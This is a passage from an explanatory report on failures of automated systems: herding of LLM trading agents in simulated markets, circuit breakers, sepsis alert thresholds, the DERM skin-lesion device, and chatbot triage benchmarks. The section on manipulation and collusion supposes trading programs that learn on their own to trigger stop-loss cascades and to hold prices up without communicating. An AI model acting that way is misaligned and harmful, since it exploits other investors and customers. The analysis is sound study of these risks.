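Many market makers in individual shares had set their systems to pause after a sharp move, and at about 2:45 these systems paused together. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real and whether exchanges might later cancel their trades. Some firms resumed trading at less attractive prices, while a significant number left the market. Retail customers' stop-loss orders then triggered sales in a market with few buyers. Some orders were filled at stub quotes, placeholder prices that market makers post when they don't want to trade, so shares changed hands for a penny or for as much as $100,000.

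Researchers disagree about how much blame the high-frequency traders deserve. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined E-Mini trades account by account and found that these traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change when prices fell. They would not have absorbed the fund's sale, because they and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but worsened it by taking the last good prices before everyone else. Both findings can be true, because the same trading pattern can do much more harm when buyers are scarce than on an ordinary day.

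The fund's own part is also disputed. Nanex, a market data company, argues that the fund never sent orders that would execute immediately. To counter this, Kirilenko and colleagues cite Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half of the fund's orders were market orders, which execute immediately at whatever price is available.

Neither event involved a language model, and an agent that takes four minutes to decide couldn't have joined the 14-second burst of trading. But software can still follow a rule that makes sense only in calm markets, and market makers can still withdraw at the same time. A retail agent also trades far less money than Knight or the mutual fund did, so thousands of agents would have to act like one large trader to have a comparable effect.

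### When many agents follow one signal

Suppose 100 agents each hold 300 shares of the same company, and each has a 5% chance of selling everything in any given hour. If they decide independently, about five sell in a typical hour, or 1,500 shares, and 20 or more would almost never sell in the same hour. If they all use the same model and read the same news feed, and so reach the same decision, nobody sells in 95% of hours. In the other 5%, all 100 sell, putting 30,000 shares on the market together.

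The average is 1,500 shares an hour in both cases, and each customer sees an agent that sells in about one hour out of 20. A customer, or a broker testing one agent at a time, can't tell the two cases apart.

Wang and Saxena, whose tests showed three models selling on a fake headline, simulated an hour of trading in a single $100 stock to see what happens when many such agents trade together. "Value traders" bought when the price fell below $100 and sold when it rose above that. Each agent held 300 shares, made a decision every four minutes, and bought or sold as often as the real models had in the same circumstances. Ten minutes in, a fake report of an accounting investigation appeared in most agents' news feeds.

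The price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents acting like DeepSeek V4 Flash, in 92% of runs with 200 agents, and in every run with 300. Yet 200 agents hold only 60,000 shares in total, and the same market could absorb a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes with a price fall of just 2.6%. The agents pushed the price down further because each sold its whole position in one order, and all their orders arrived within about four minutes.

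Some agents also worsened crashes they hadn't started. A large outside sale, modelled on the one in 2010, lowered the price by 9.2% on its own and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents present. When the DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the price fell by 35.9%. Agents acting like GPT-5.6 Luna made no difference, because Luna didn't trade on price moves without a headline.

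The result depends heavily on timing. When each agent had its own decision interval of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash after the headline in only 13% of runs, although 600 still did so in 97%. Separate intervals are probably more realistic, since customers' agents don't share a clock. Giving the agents five different investing styles also helped when there were 200 of them, but not when there were 400. Mixing the three models barely helped.

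The simulated share is thinly traded, and a heavily traded one would need many more agents. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough. That is about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood had reported, but they would all have to hold the same share and follow the same model. This condition is hard to meet for a large company's share and easier for an obscure stock or a memecoin.

The evidence from live prices is more modest. The leaderboard in DX's second fleet steered many agents towards the same coins, but it did not cause a crash.

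Regulators and politicians have taken the possibility of herding seriously. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about AI agents on registered brokerages, including whether the agents might make correlated decisions.

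### Manipulation and collusion without instructions

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the whole financial system, warned of a different danger, that AI systems could manipulate markets and even create crises because crises are profitable. The OECD's *Potential Market Crisis from Autonomous AI Trading Systems*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, classes this as a hazard because no such incident had occurred.

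A trading program could learn to manipulate prices even if nobody has told it what manipulation is or asked it to manipulate anything. Suppose it learns by trial and error, and its only measure of success is profit. It sells a thinly traded share short, and its selling happens to trigger other investors' stop-loss orders. The price drops, and the program buys back at a profit. If this works often enough, the program will do it more.

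Collusion can develop in a similar way. Suppose two market-making programs split 1,000 trades a minute equally. If both charge customers 4 cents a trade, each earns $20 a minute. If one cuts its charge to 3 cents, it takes all the business and earns $30 in the first minute. Its rival then drops to 1 cent, the first program matches that, and each earns $5 a minute. Over three minutes, the program that undercut earns $40, but it would have earned $60 if both had stayed at 4 cents. After many such rounds, both programs may settle on 4 cents without exchanging a message.

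This arithmetic shows only that the incentive exists. For the high price to last, each program must learn to make the other's price cuts unprofitable, and a newcomer charging 2 cents could still bring the price down. The concern applies more to programs that adjust themselves after every trade than to a retail customer's chatbot, which normally doesn't retrain on its results.

Deliberate manipulation through other people's agents requires much less sophistication. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, someone who sold the share short before posting the fake headline would profit from the crash without hacking any agents, and the agents' customers would bear the losses.

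### What can stop a cascade

Pre-trade controls are automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market. American rules already required brokers such as Knight to have them. A check on the router's output could have caught Knight's duplicate orders within seconds, but such a control can check only the orders that pass through it. If 400 customers each sell 300 shares, every order is a normal size. The 2010 sale was intentional, so a check for erroneous orders might well have let it through.

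A kill switch cancels a system's open orders or cuts the system off from the market. European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have one. It can't undo completed trades, and it helps only if a person or an automatic rule triggers it in time. Knight had no clear guidance on when its engineers should disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it traded.

In Wang and Saxena's simulation, an automatic safeguard froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, without waiting for the language model. This cut the average drop after the fake headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%, but it also caused false alarms, up to 2.4 an hour in calm markets with 400 agents acting like Gemini 3.5 Flash.

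Stopping an agent is very different from making it sell. When the simulated agents sold automatically after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their own limits. A stop-loss can protect one investor but still be dangerous if thousands set it at the same level.

Exchanges can halt trading for everyone. The five-second pause in 2010 gave buyers time to return to the E-Mini but did not prevent the second crisis in individual shares. American exchanges now also use Limit Up-Limit Down. In Wang and Saxena's version, the price of a large stock may not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading pauses if it stays at that limit for 15 seconds. The pause did not start in any of 300 fake-headline runs, because the agents spread their selling over about four minutes and the average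 fell along with the price.

As a last resort, exchanges can cancel trades afterwards. On the evening of the flash crash, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $17 therefore did not get it back. Such a cutoff also doesn't help a firm in Knight's position if it has traded a share only 10% from its usual price. The prospect of cancellation does some harm during a crash, because a market maker that buys and sells the same share could be left holding it if an exchange cancels only the sale. In 2010, firms gave this as one of their reasons for pulling back from trading.

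Crypto markets lack several of these protections. An individual crypto exchange can reject orders or pause its own trading, but Limit Up-Limit Down doesn't cover tokens, and no body like FINRA can cancel clearly erroneous trades across all the places where a token trades. A completed transfer on a blockchain is normally final, so no exchange could reverse the transfer once Lobstar Wilde had sent its tokens away.

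Crypto exchanges also liquidate leveraged positions automatically, which has much the same effect as a stop-loss sale. These liquidations can cascade without AI agents, which is a reason to be sceptical of claims that agents caused the wave of crypto liquidations in October 2025. To show that agents started it, investigators would need order records linking the first sales to them.

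## How a triage score misses the sick and alarms the well

Hospitals that use software to find their sickest patients have to choose a threshold for raising an alarm, much as an exchange has to choose how far prices must fall before it halts trading. Ordinary price moves will stop the market if the exchange's limit is too tight, and the halt will come after most of the damage if it is too loose.

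### From measurements to an alarm

Engineers build a risk model from the records of past patients whose outcomes they already know. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, a computer uses these records to choose a weight for each measurement. For a new patient, it adds up the weighted measurements to get a total, *s*, and converts the total into a risk between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

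Suppose normal readings give a total of −4, which corresponds to a risk of 1.8%. If a fever and a fast pulse each add 1, the total becomes −2 and the risk rises to about 12%. Many newer models replace the weighted sum with a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

The hospital then chooses the threshold that triggers an alert. *Sensitivity* is the share of emergencies that trigger an alert, and *specificity* is the share of other patients who trigger none. Lowering the threshold catches more emergencies but causes more false alarms.

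Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients are emergencies, and the software has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It catches 180 emergencies and misses 20. It also raises an alarm for 10% of the other 9,800 patients, which is 980 false alarms. Of the 1,160 alarms, 180 are real, or about 16%. A doctor told that the system is "90% accurate" would probably expect a much higher share of the alarms to be real.

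The share of alarms that are real, known as the *positive predictive value*, depends heavily on how common emergencies are. With the same sensitivity and specificity:

| Emergencies per 10,000 patients | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 998 | 1.8% |
| 200 | 180 | 20 | 980 | 15.5% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 800 | 69.2% |

### Where to set the threshold

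A low share of real alarms doesn't mean that the threshold is wrong. Let *p* be a patient's risk, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If staff escalate the case, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If they don't, it is *p* × *M*. Escalating is cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for escalation is a probability of 1/51, or just under 2%. Staff should then escalate even a patient who is almost 98% likely to be fine.

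In the example, 200 of 10,000 patients (2%) have emergencies. If each false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and each missed emergency as a loss of 50, then without the software, checking everyone (a total loss of 9,800) is about as bad as checking no one (10,000). With the software, 980 false alarms and 20 misses give a total loss of 1,980. An alarm raises a patient's risk of having an emergency from 2% to about 16%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.2%.

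The rule works only if the score is a true probability, and many scores aren't. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, sells a model that scores patients from 0 to 100 for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. The rule also uses a fixed value for the harm of a false alarm, although each false alarm may make staff slower to answer the next alarm.

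Epic told Becker's, a hospital trade publication, that each organisation chooses its own threshold. Dutta and colleagues ran the current version of the model silently on 198,494 patient encounters at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. At a threshold of 9, it caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of all encounters. About 11% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. Higher thresholds increased the share of alerts that were correct, but never above 50%, even at scores few patients reached. The researchers also weighed true alerts against false ones, varying how much harm they assumed a false alarm did compared with a miss, and found that the model helped only when that relative harm was small.

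### Two versions of one sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised alerts for 6,971 patients but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Staff had already treated most of the sepsis patients it caught. Only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or about one in every 38 patients flagged.

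Researchers often summarise such a model by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Michigan figure was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by the American government health institute NHLBI, describes 0.63 as "63% effective", which is easy to misread as the share of cases caught, which was 33%.

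Other hospitals' results were similar. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the first version and found an AUROC of 0.65. Vaidya, a health-care journalist, quotes an Epic spokesperson as replying that the review mostly covered first-generation models and that researchers have since validated the current one.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses decision trees that each health system refits to its own records. At all four systems, the new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, compared with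 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% of those flagged by the old one.

Epic's reply to the review is only partly reassuring. The new version is clearly better, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged still didn't have sepsis. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version and that more than 100 organisations still used the first.

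Neither version has strong evidence that it saves lives. Dutta and colleagues know of one study that suggests a benefit. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the first version. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, so if the alerts led staff to record more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen even if no one lived longer.

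### Labels that stand in for illness

A model learns to predict its *label*, which is whatever its developers record as the outcome. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the 2021 study, attributed much of the gap between Michigan's results and Epic's to the label. Epic had identified sepsis by billing codes, which he called imprecise in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hospitals assign these codes to get paid, and the codes are a poor guide to when an illness began.

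Even standard clinical definitions of sepsis differ. Dutta and colleagues scored the same encounters against three of them, one each from clinical research, hospital quality reporting and public health surveillance. Depending on the definition, between 1.2% and 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, and the model's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital could therefore make the same software look better or worse by choosing a different definition.

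The research definition, which the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues also used, has a more serious weakness. It counts a patient as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whom both the software and the staff missed therefore counts as a correct negative. The 60% sensitivity covers only sepsis that staff eventually treated, so the true figure could be lower.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines the best-known case of a misleading label. American health systems used a commercial program to choose patients for extra help. The program predicted each patient's future health-care costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees specialists and costs $10,000 a year while the other can't get appointments and costs $5,000. An accurate forecast of costs will rank the second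 patient lower.

The program predicted costs, and health systems spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Testing how well the program predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

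In a 2026 study, Wong and colleagues compared the new sepsis model's results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those explained by the groups' sepsis rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison relies on the same label. If staff were slower to suspect infection in one group and never treated some of its cases, the comparison would miss those cases.

### Patients unlike those in the training data

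In real hospitals, sensitivity and specificity change with the patients, although the table above held them fixed as emergencies became more common. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the first version of the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions at once. A fast pulse and low blood pressure stand out in a walk-in patient with a sprained ankle, but many patients on a cancer ward have both without having sepsis.

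Refitting the model to local records did not remove this effect. Among the cases counted in the 2026 study, sepsis was more than twice as common at the University of Michigan as at MetroHealth, a public safety-net hospital in Cleveland. Yet 13% of Michigan's alerts were real, compared with 20% of MetroHealth's, although the higher base rate alone would have made Michigan's share larger. Michigan's share was smaller because the model's specificity was 83% there and 96% at MetroHealth. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within one hospital system, where the AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

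A threshold that works at one hospital doesn't necessarily work at another either. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed to alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer of its cases, and the software would not have warned staff that the threshold was wrong for their patients.

### Missing results and changed routines

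The sepsis model is unreliable early in a visit if the laboratory hasn't yet reported a complete blood count. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and discarded first-hour scores for patients without a count. They then had to exclude patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour, who made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. If those patients count as missed, Michigan's sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42%. The harm may be smaller than this drop suggests, since staff probably already suspected an infection in patients who met the definition so early.

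New equipment can have a similar effect. Suppose a hospital buys a blood analyser that reads 10% higher than the old one. Every patient's score shifts slightly, although nobody has become sicker, and a threshold that used to flag 15% of patients may now flag 20%. Staff may assume the extra alerts mean that more patients are seriously ill that week.

Alerts also change what staff do. A nurse who sees one may order a culture and antibiotics, and these orders are part of the definition of sepsis. The alert can therefore help create the record later used to judge whether it was correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in the 2026 study, though sepsis rates at their four sites stayed close to past levels. Dutta and colleagues avoided it by hiding the scores from clinicians. They found no drift in accuracy from week to week, but their study lasted less than six months.

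### Alerts that arrive after the doctor has acted

The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could therefore raise the patient's score and trigger an alert about a condition the doctor already suspected. In a test by Kamran and colleagues, which Dutta and colleagues cite, the first version's AUROC was 0.62 overall but 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers used only scores from before treatment began.

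The second version does better here, though the evidence is mixed. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues reran the comparison using only scores produced before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which doctors often use to check for sepsis. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases the model caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the site.

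Dutta and colleagues found no decline under the research definition when they used only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order. But with scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They still conclude that early scores were not significantly worse, which is hard to reconcile with that fall. A separate measure of precision rose in the same test, which suggests that the remaining patients were sicker on average and therefore harder to tell apart. This may explain part of the fall.

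### Devices that diagnose without a clinician

The sepsis model scores every adult in the hospital every 15 minutes, and staff make the diagnosis. Devices that diagnose on their own have much narrower tasks. LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR) checks only whether diabetic eye disease is serious enough to need a specialist. It requires photographs from a specified camera, and if they are too poor to read, the patient needs new ones or a referral.

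DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, applies the same approach to suspected skin cancer. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), by NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the NHS, describes how it works. After a family doctor refers a patient urgently, trained staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone. DERM then gives the lesion one of seven labels. If the lesion has features of more than one type, it gets the label for the most serious type.

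If DERM labels a lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway with advice about what to watch for, without a clinician looking at the image. A dermatologist reviews all other cases. In May 2025, NICE approved DERM for three years of use while hospitals gather more evidence, and it left its recommendations unchanged at its latest review in March 2026. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises new sites to consider having a clinician check DERM's decisions at first, and to let it work alone once they are confident in how they use it.

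In Skin Analytics' own NHS data, DERM's sensitivity for cancer was 97%, and the company assumes a specificity of 42% in its economic model. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so about 600 of every 10,000 lesions that DERM can assess would be cancers. DERM would miss 18 of them and correctly clear about 3,950 of the rest, or one missed cancer for every 220 lesions it cleared. Since DERM can't assess about a quarter of referred lesions, it would clear roughly 30% of all referrals, which is also NHS England's estimate.

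Results are more consistent on how many cancers DERM catches than on how much work it saves. In two studies that NICE reviewed, its sensitivity was 94% and 96%, close to dermatologists' 97% and 94%, though neither study was designed to show equivalence. Its specificity was 73% in one study, about the same as for dermatologists working from images, but only 45% in the other, where dermatologists who saw patients in person reached 77%.

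Much of the evidence comes from work involving Skin Analytics. Company staff co-wrote *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023), which reports 95% to 100% sensitivity for melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, at two NHS hospitals. In a commentary with the same title, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) note that the algorithm changed partway through the study, so the results cover two versions of the product.

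*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent test. It followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at an NHS trust in north-west England, where a dermatologist checked every case that DERM would have discharged. These checks found four cancers that DERM had labelled benign: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread. DERM may have missed more, because the dermatologists discharged 231 other patients without a biopsy to confirm that they were healthy.

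Earnshaw and colleagues give DERM a sensitivity of 95.3% among biopsied lesions. The misses include three cancers, one of them an invasive melanoma, that DERM had labelled as precancerous. Those patients still saw a dermatologist, and counting their cancers as caught for triage purposes raises sensitivity to about 97%. Among biopsied lesions with no earlier remote review, DERM named the exact condition in only 28.6%, compared with 61.6% for dermatologists. However, DERM is designed to pick the most serious plausible label, so it will often name the wrong condition.

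DERM also limits its errors by excluding some cases. It doesn't assess children, lesions wider than 2.3 cm, or lesions that are ulcerated or obscured by hair, tattoos or scars. In the north-west England study, it couldn't analyse 208 of the 1,230 images, and all 208 went to a dermatologist. A hospital sepsis score can also lack the information it needs, but a patient without a reliable score triggers no alert, which looks the same as a low risk to a busy nurse.

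Turning a case away can be better than guessing when a device has had little testing on similar patients, such as people with darker skin. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for less than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in Britain, so researchers have few cases to test. In the company's recent data, DERM missed no cancers in people with brown or black skin, but so few cases are weak evidence of its accuracy. If there had been ten cancers, a device that misses a quarter of cancers on average would still have had a 6% chance of catching all ten.

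NICE therefore requires a clinician to review these patients' cases. According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, the company's platform can automatically send patients with the two darkest skin types to a clinician if DERM would have discharged them. They make up about 2% to 4% of patients, so reviewing them adds little to dermatologists' work.

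## How a chatbot gives the wrong urgency

A general chatbot accepts whatever a person types, whereas DERM is used only after a doctor's referral and rejects images it can't read. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that advise patients, cites a poll by the American health research group KFF in which 32% of adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician.

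A sepsis model receives the same kinds of measurement for every patient, but a chatbot may receive a message like "my chest is tight and my inhaler isn't really helping". It then has to either answer at once or ask a question first. Nothing requires the patient to report her pulse or the chatbot to ask for it.

Suppose a woman with asthma sends that message. Four things can go wrong. She may leave out that she has used her inhaler four times since breakfast. The chatbot may not ask. It may have every fact, recognise that she is struggling to breathe, and still advise her to see a doctor tomorrow. Or it may tell her to go to hospital now, and she may stay at home because the same reply mentioned that anxiety can feel similar. She stays at home in every case, but the remedies differ. A model with better medical judgement would give better advice about the facts it has, but it still couldn't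 use facts that nobody mentioned or make her go to hospital.

### Recognising danger but advising a wait

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known test of a chatbot's own judgement. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, and the researchers tested it from January 9 to 11. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. Each of the resulting 60 vignettes, or short written cases, had 16 variants, which produced 960 responses in total. The variants differed in the patient's race and sex, whether somebody else had offered an opinion, and whether there was an obstacle to care, such as poor insurance.

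For each one, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had set the right answer beforehand. In half of the vignettes they accepted two neighbouring levels, and in the other half only one. The results for the vignettes with one right answer were:

| Correct advice | Responses | Right | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
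| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The over-triage was mostly mild. ChatGPT Health sent none of the patients who could have stayed at home to an emergency department, and usually told them to book an appointment. The over-triage also depended heavily on missing information. For a man with a sore throat and a negative strep test, ChatGPT Health correctly advised staying at home in all 16 responses. Without the test result, it told him to see a doctor in 13 of the 16. A careful doctor might also want that patient tested, so counting all of these as errors seems harsh.

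The under-triage is harder to excuse because the decisive facts were in the message. One vignette describes a 36-year-old man with asthma who has wheezed for 12 hours despite using his inhaler four times. His blood oxygen is low and his carbon dioxide is slightly high. ChatGPT Health's output identified the carbon dioxide level as an early sign that he wasn't ventilating well, but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences, and recommended that he see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

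It made a similar mistake with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. In several replies it correctly identified the condition as early or mild but advised a visit in a day or two, although even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency.

### Sixty-four responses, two illnesses

The 51.6% in the table, usually reported as 52%, is 33 of 64 responses. Those responses came from only four vignettes, which covered two illnesses, the asthma attack and the ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses (88%) and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32 (16%). The overall rate is far from both because it averages a very bad result with a fairly good one.

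Sixteen variants of one asthma patient can show whether race or a friend's opinion changes the model's advice, but very little about how many kinds of emergency it would miss. A model that misjudges the case when the patient is a white man will probably also misjudge it when the patient is a Black woman.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Including them with the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate to 17%, but that number is no more reliable as an estimate for real patients, because the researchers chose the mix of illnesses. The results support only the narrower conclusion that, at its launch, the product recognised classic emergencies but could fail badly on one whose danger lay in how it was developing. Because only six illnesses were tested, we can't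 tell how many others resemble the asthma case.

Giving the chatbot more data did not always improve its advice. According to the supplementary tables of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the diabetic patient got the right advice in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms. When he included his blood results, 5 of 16 responses told him to wait, and some cited his normal potassium and kidney function as reassuring. Across all emergencies, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

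### A friend's opinion and a missing banner

In half of the variants, the patient passed on someone else's view, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". Some of these remarks were falsely alarming instead of falsely reassuring. In the vignettes where doctors accepted two levels of urgency, the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without, about a fourfold increase. Ramaswamy and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 11.7, which is easy to misread as a twelvefold increase in the rate.

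The effect was also less dangerous than it sounds. Of the 32 shifts that occurred with a remark, 30 stayed within the range the doctors had accepted. Only 21 of all 40 shifts, with and without a remark, were towards less urgent care. In vignettes with one right answer, under-triage was slightly rarer when somebody had offered an opinion. The test is therefore only weak evidence that a dismissive relative can stop a chatbot from recognising an emergency. It is more worrying that when the doctors accepted either an emergency visit or a wait of a day or two, ChatGPT Health chose the wait 73% of the time.

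The crisis messages failed more plainly. ChatGPT Health can show a banner that links to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. The researchers wrote seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, again with and without test results, and the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. In one scenario, a man had thought of a specific method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms, but in none when his message also included normal blood results, even though such results don't make a suicidal patient any safer.

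Ramaswamy and colleagues also conclude that the banner appeared more reliably for patients who had no method in mind than for those who did. That claim is weaker because it rests mostly on one scenario, which produced 23 of the 41 banners. The inconsistency itself is well established, and it matters because users can't learn when to rely on a warning that appears inconsistently for no medical reason.

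### How the answer format changes the score

The prompt in this test required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose a single letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. According to Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product and that the company continually updates the model.

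The objection to the format can be tested, and Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested it on other models. They ran the same 60 vignettes, in their basic variant only, through six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. An AI system rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, and a physician checked that the rewriting had not changed the urgency. On the four emergency vignettes, the results were:

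| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A letter, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | A letter only | 20.8% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50.0% |

The most natural format scored worst, which is a problem for critics of the original study. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued in an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but they withdrew that as a general claim in the revised version.

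But the 50% overstates the danger. Every under-triaged answer fell just one level short. For ketoacidosis without blood results, the models told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. A patient who followed this advice would probably be safe. However, the scale has no level for "today", so the two language models that graded each answer by its main recommendation often graded this advice as "within 24–48 hours".

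The answer format can also shift the score in the opposite direction. In an asthma case the researchers wrote themselves, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models chose it in all 25 runs in both formats.

Doctors also disagree about the right answer. A physician who audited some of the responses for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed with the original label for the asthma patient, whose case accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. The three physicians in the original study agreed closely with one another, but they worked from the same set of guidelines, which one of them had compiled.

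The fall from 52% to 17% under the original prompt doesn't show that newer models do better, because the 52% covers all 16 variants. On the basic variant alone, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes, or 25%, which is hardly different from 17% with so few cases. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, which OpenAI didn't offer in their region, so their results can't show whether the product has improved.

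The most useful finding may be about the models' free-text answers. About 60% of them made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked at least one question. These answers only work if the patient does the checking or replies.

### Why a model's accuracy doesn't reach its users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested how people choose a course of action with a chatbot's help. Doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in Britain to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever source they would normally use at home, such as an internet search. Participants imagined themselves as the patient, chose a course of action and listed the conditions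 they had considered.

When the models received a full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models.

Across the three models, only 66% to 73% of conversations mentioned a relevant condition, well below the models' scores when given the full scenario. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. In the other 9, a doctor would probably have kept asking questions.

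Users often left out relevant conditions that the models had mentioned. If a model mentions one in 66% of conversations and users list one in at most 34.5%, then users dropped it in nearly half of those conversations, or more. The models offered 2.2 possible conditions on average, and about a third were right. Users listed 1.3, of which 39% were right, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct suggestion. To someone without medical training, a list containing both "migraine" and "bleeding around the brain" may look like a choice between two reasonable options.

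Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two users sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

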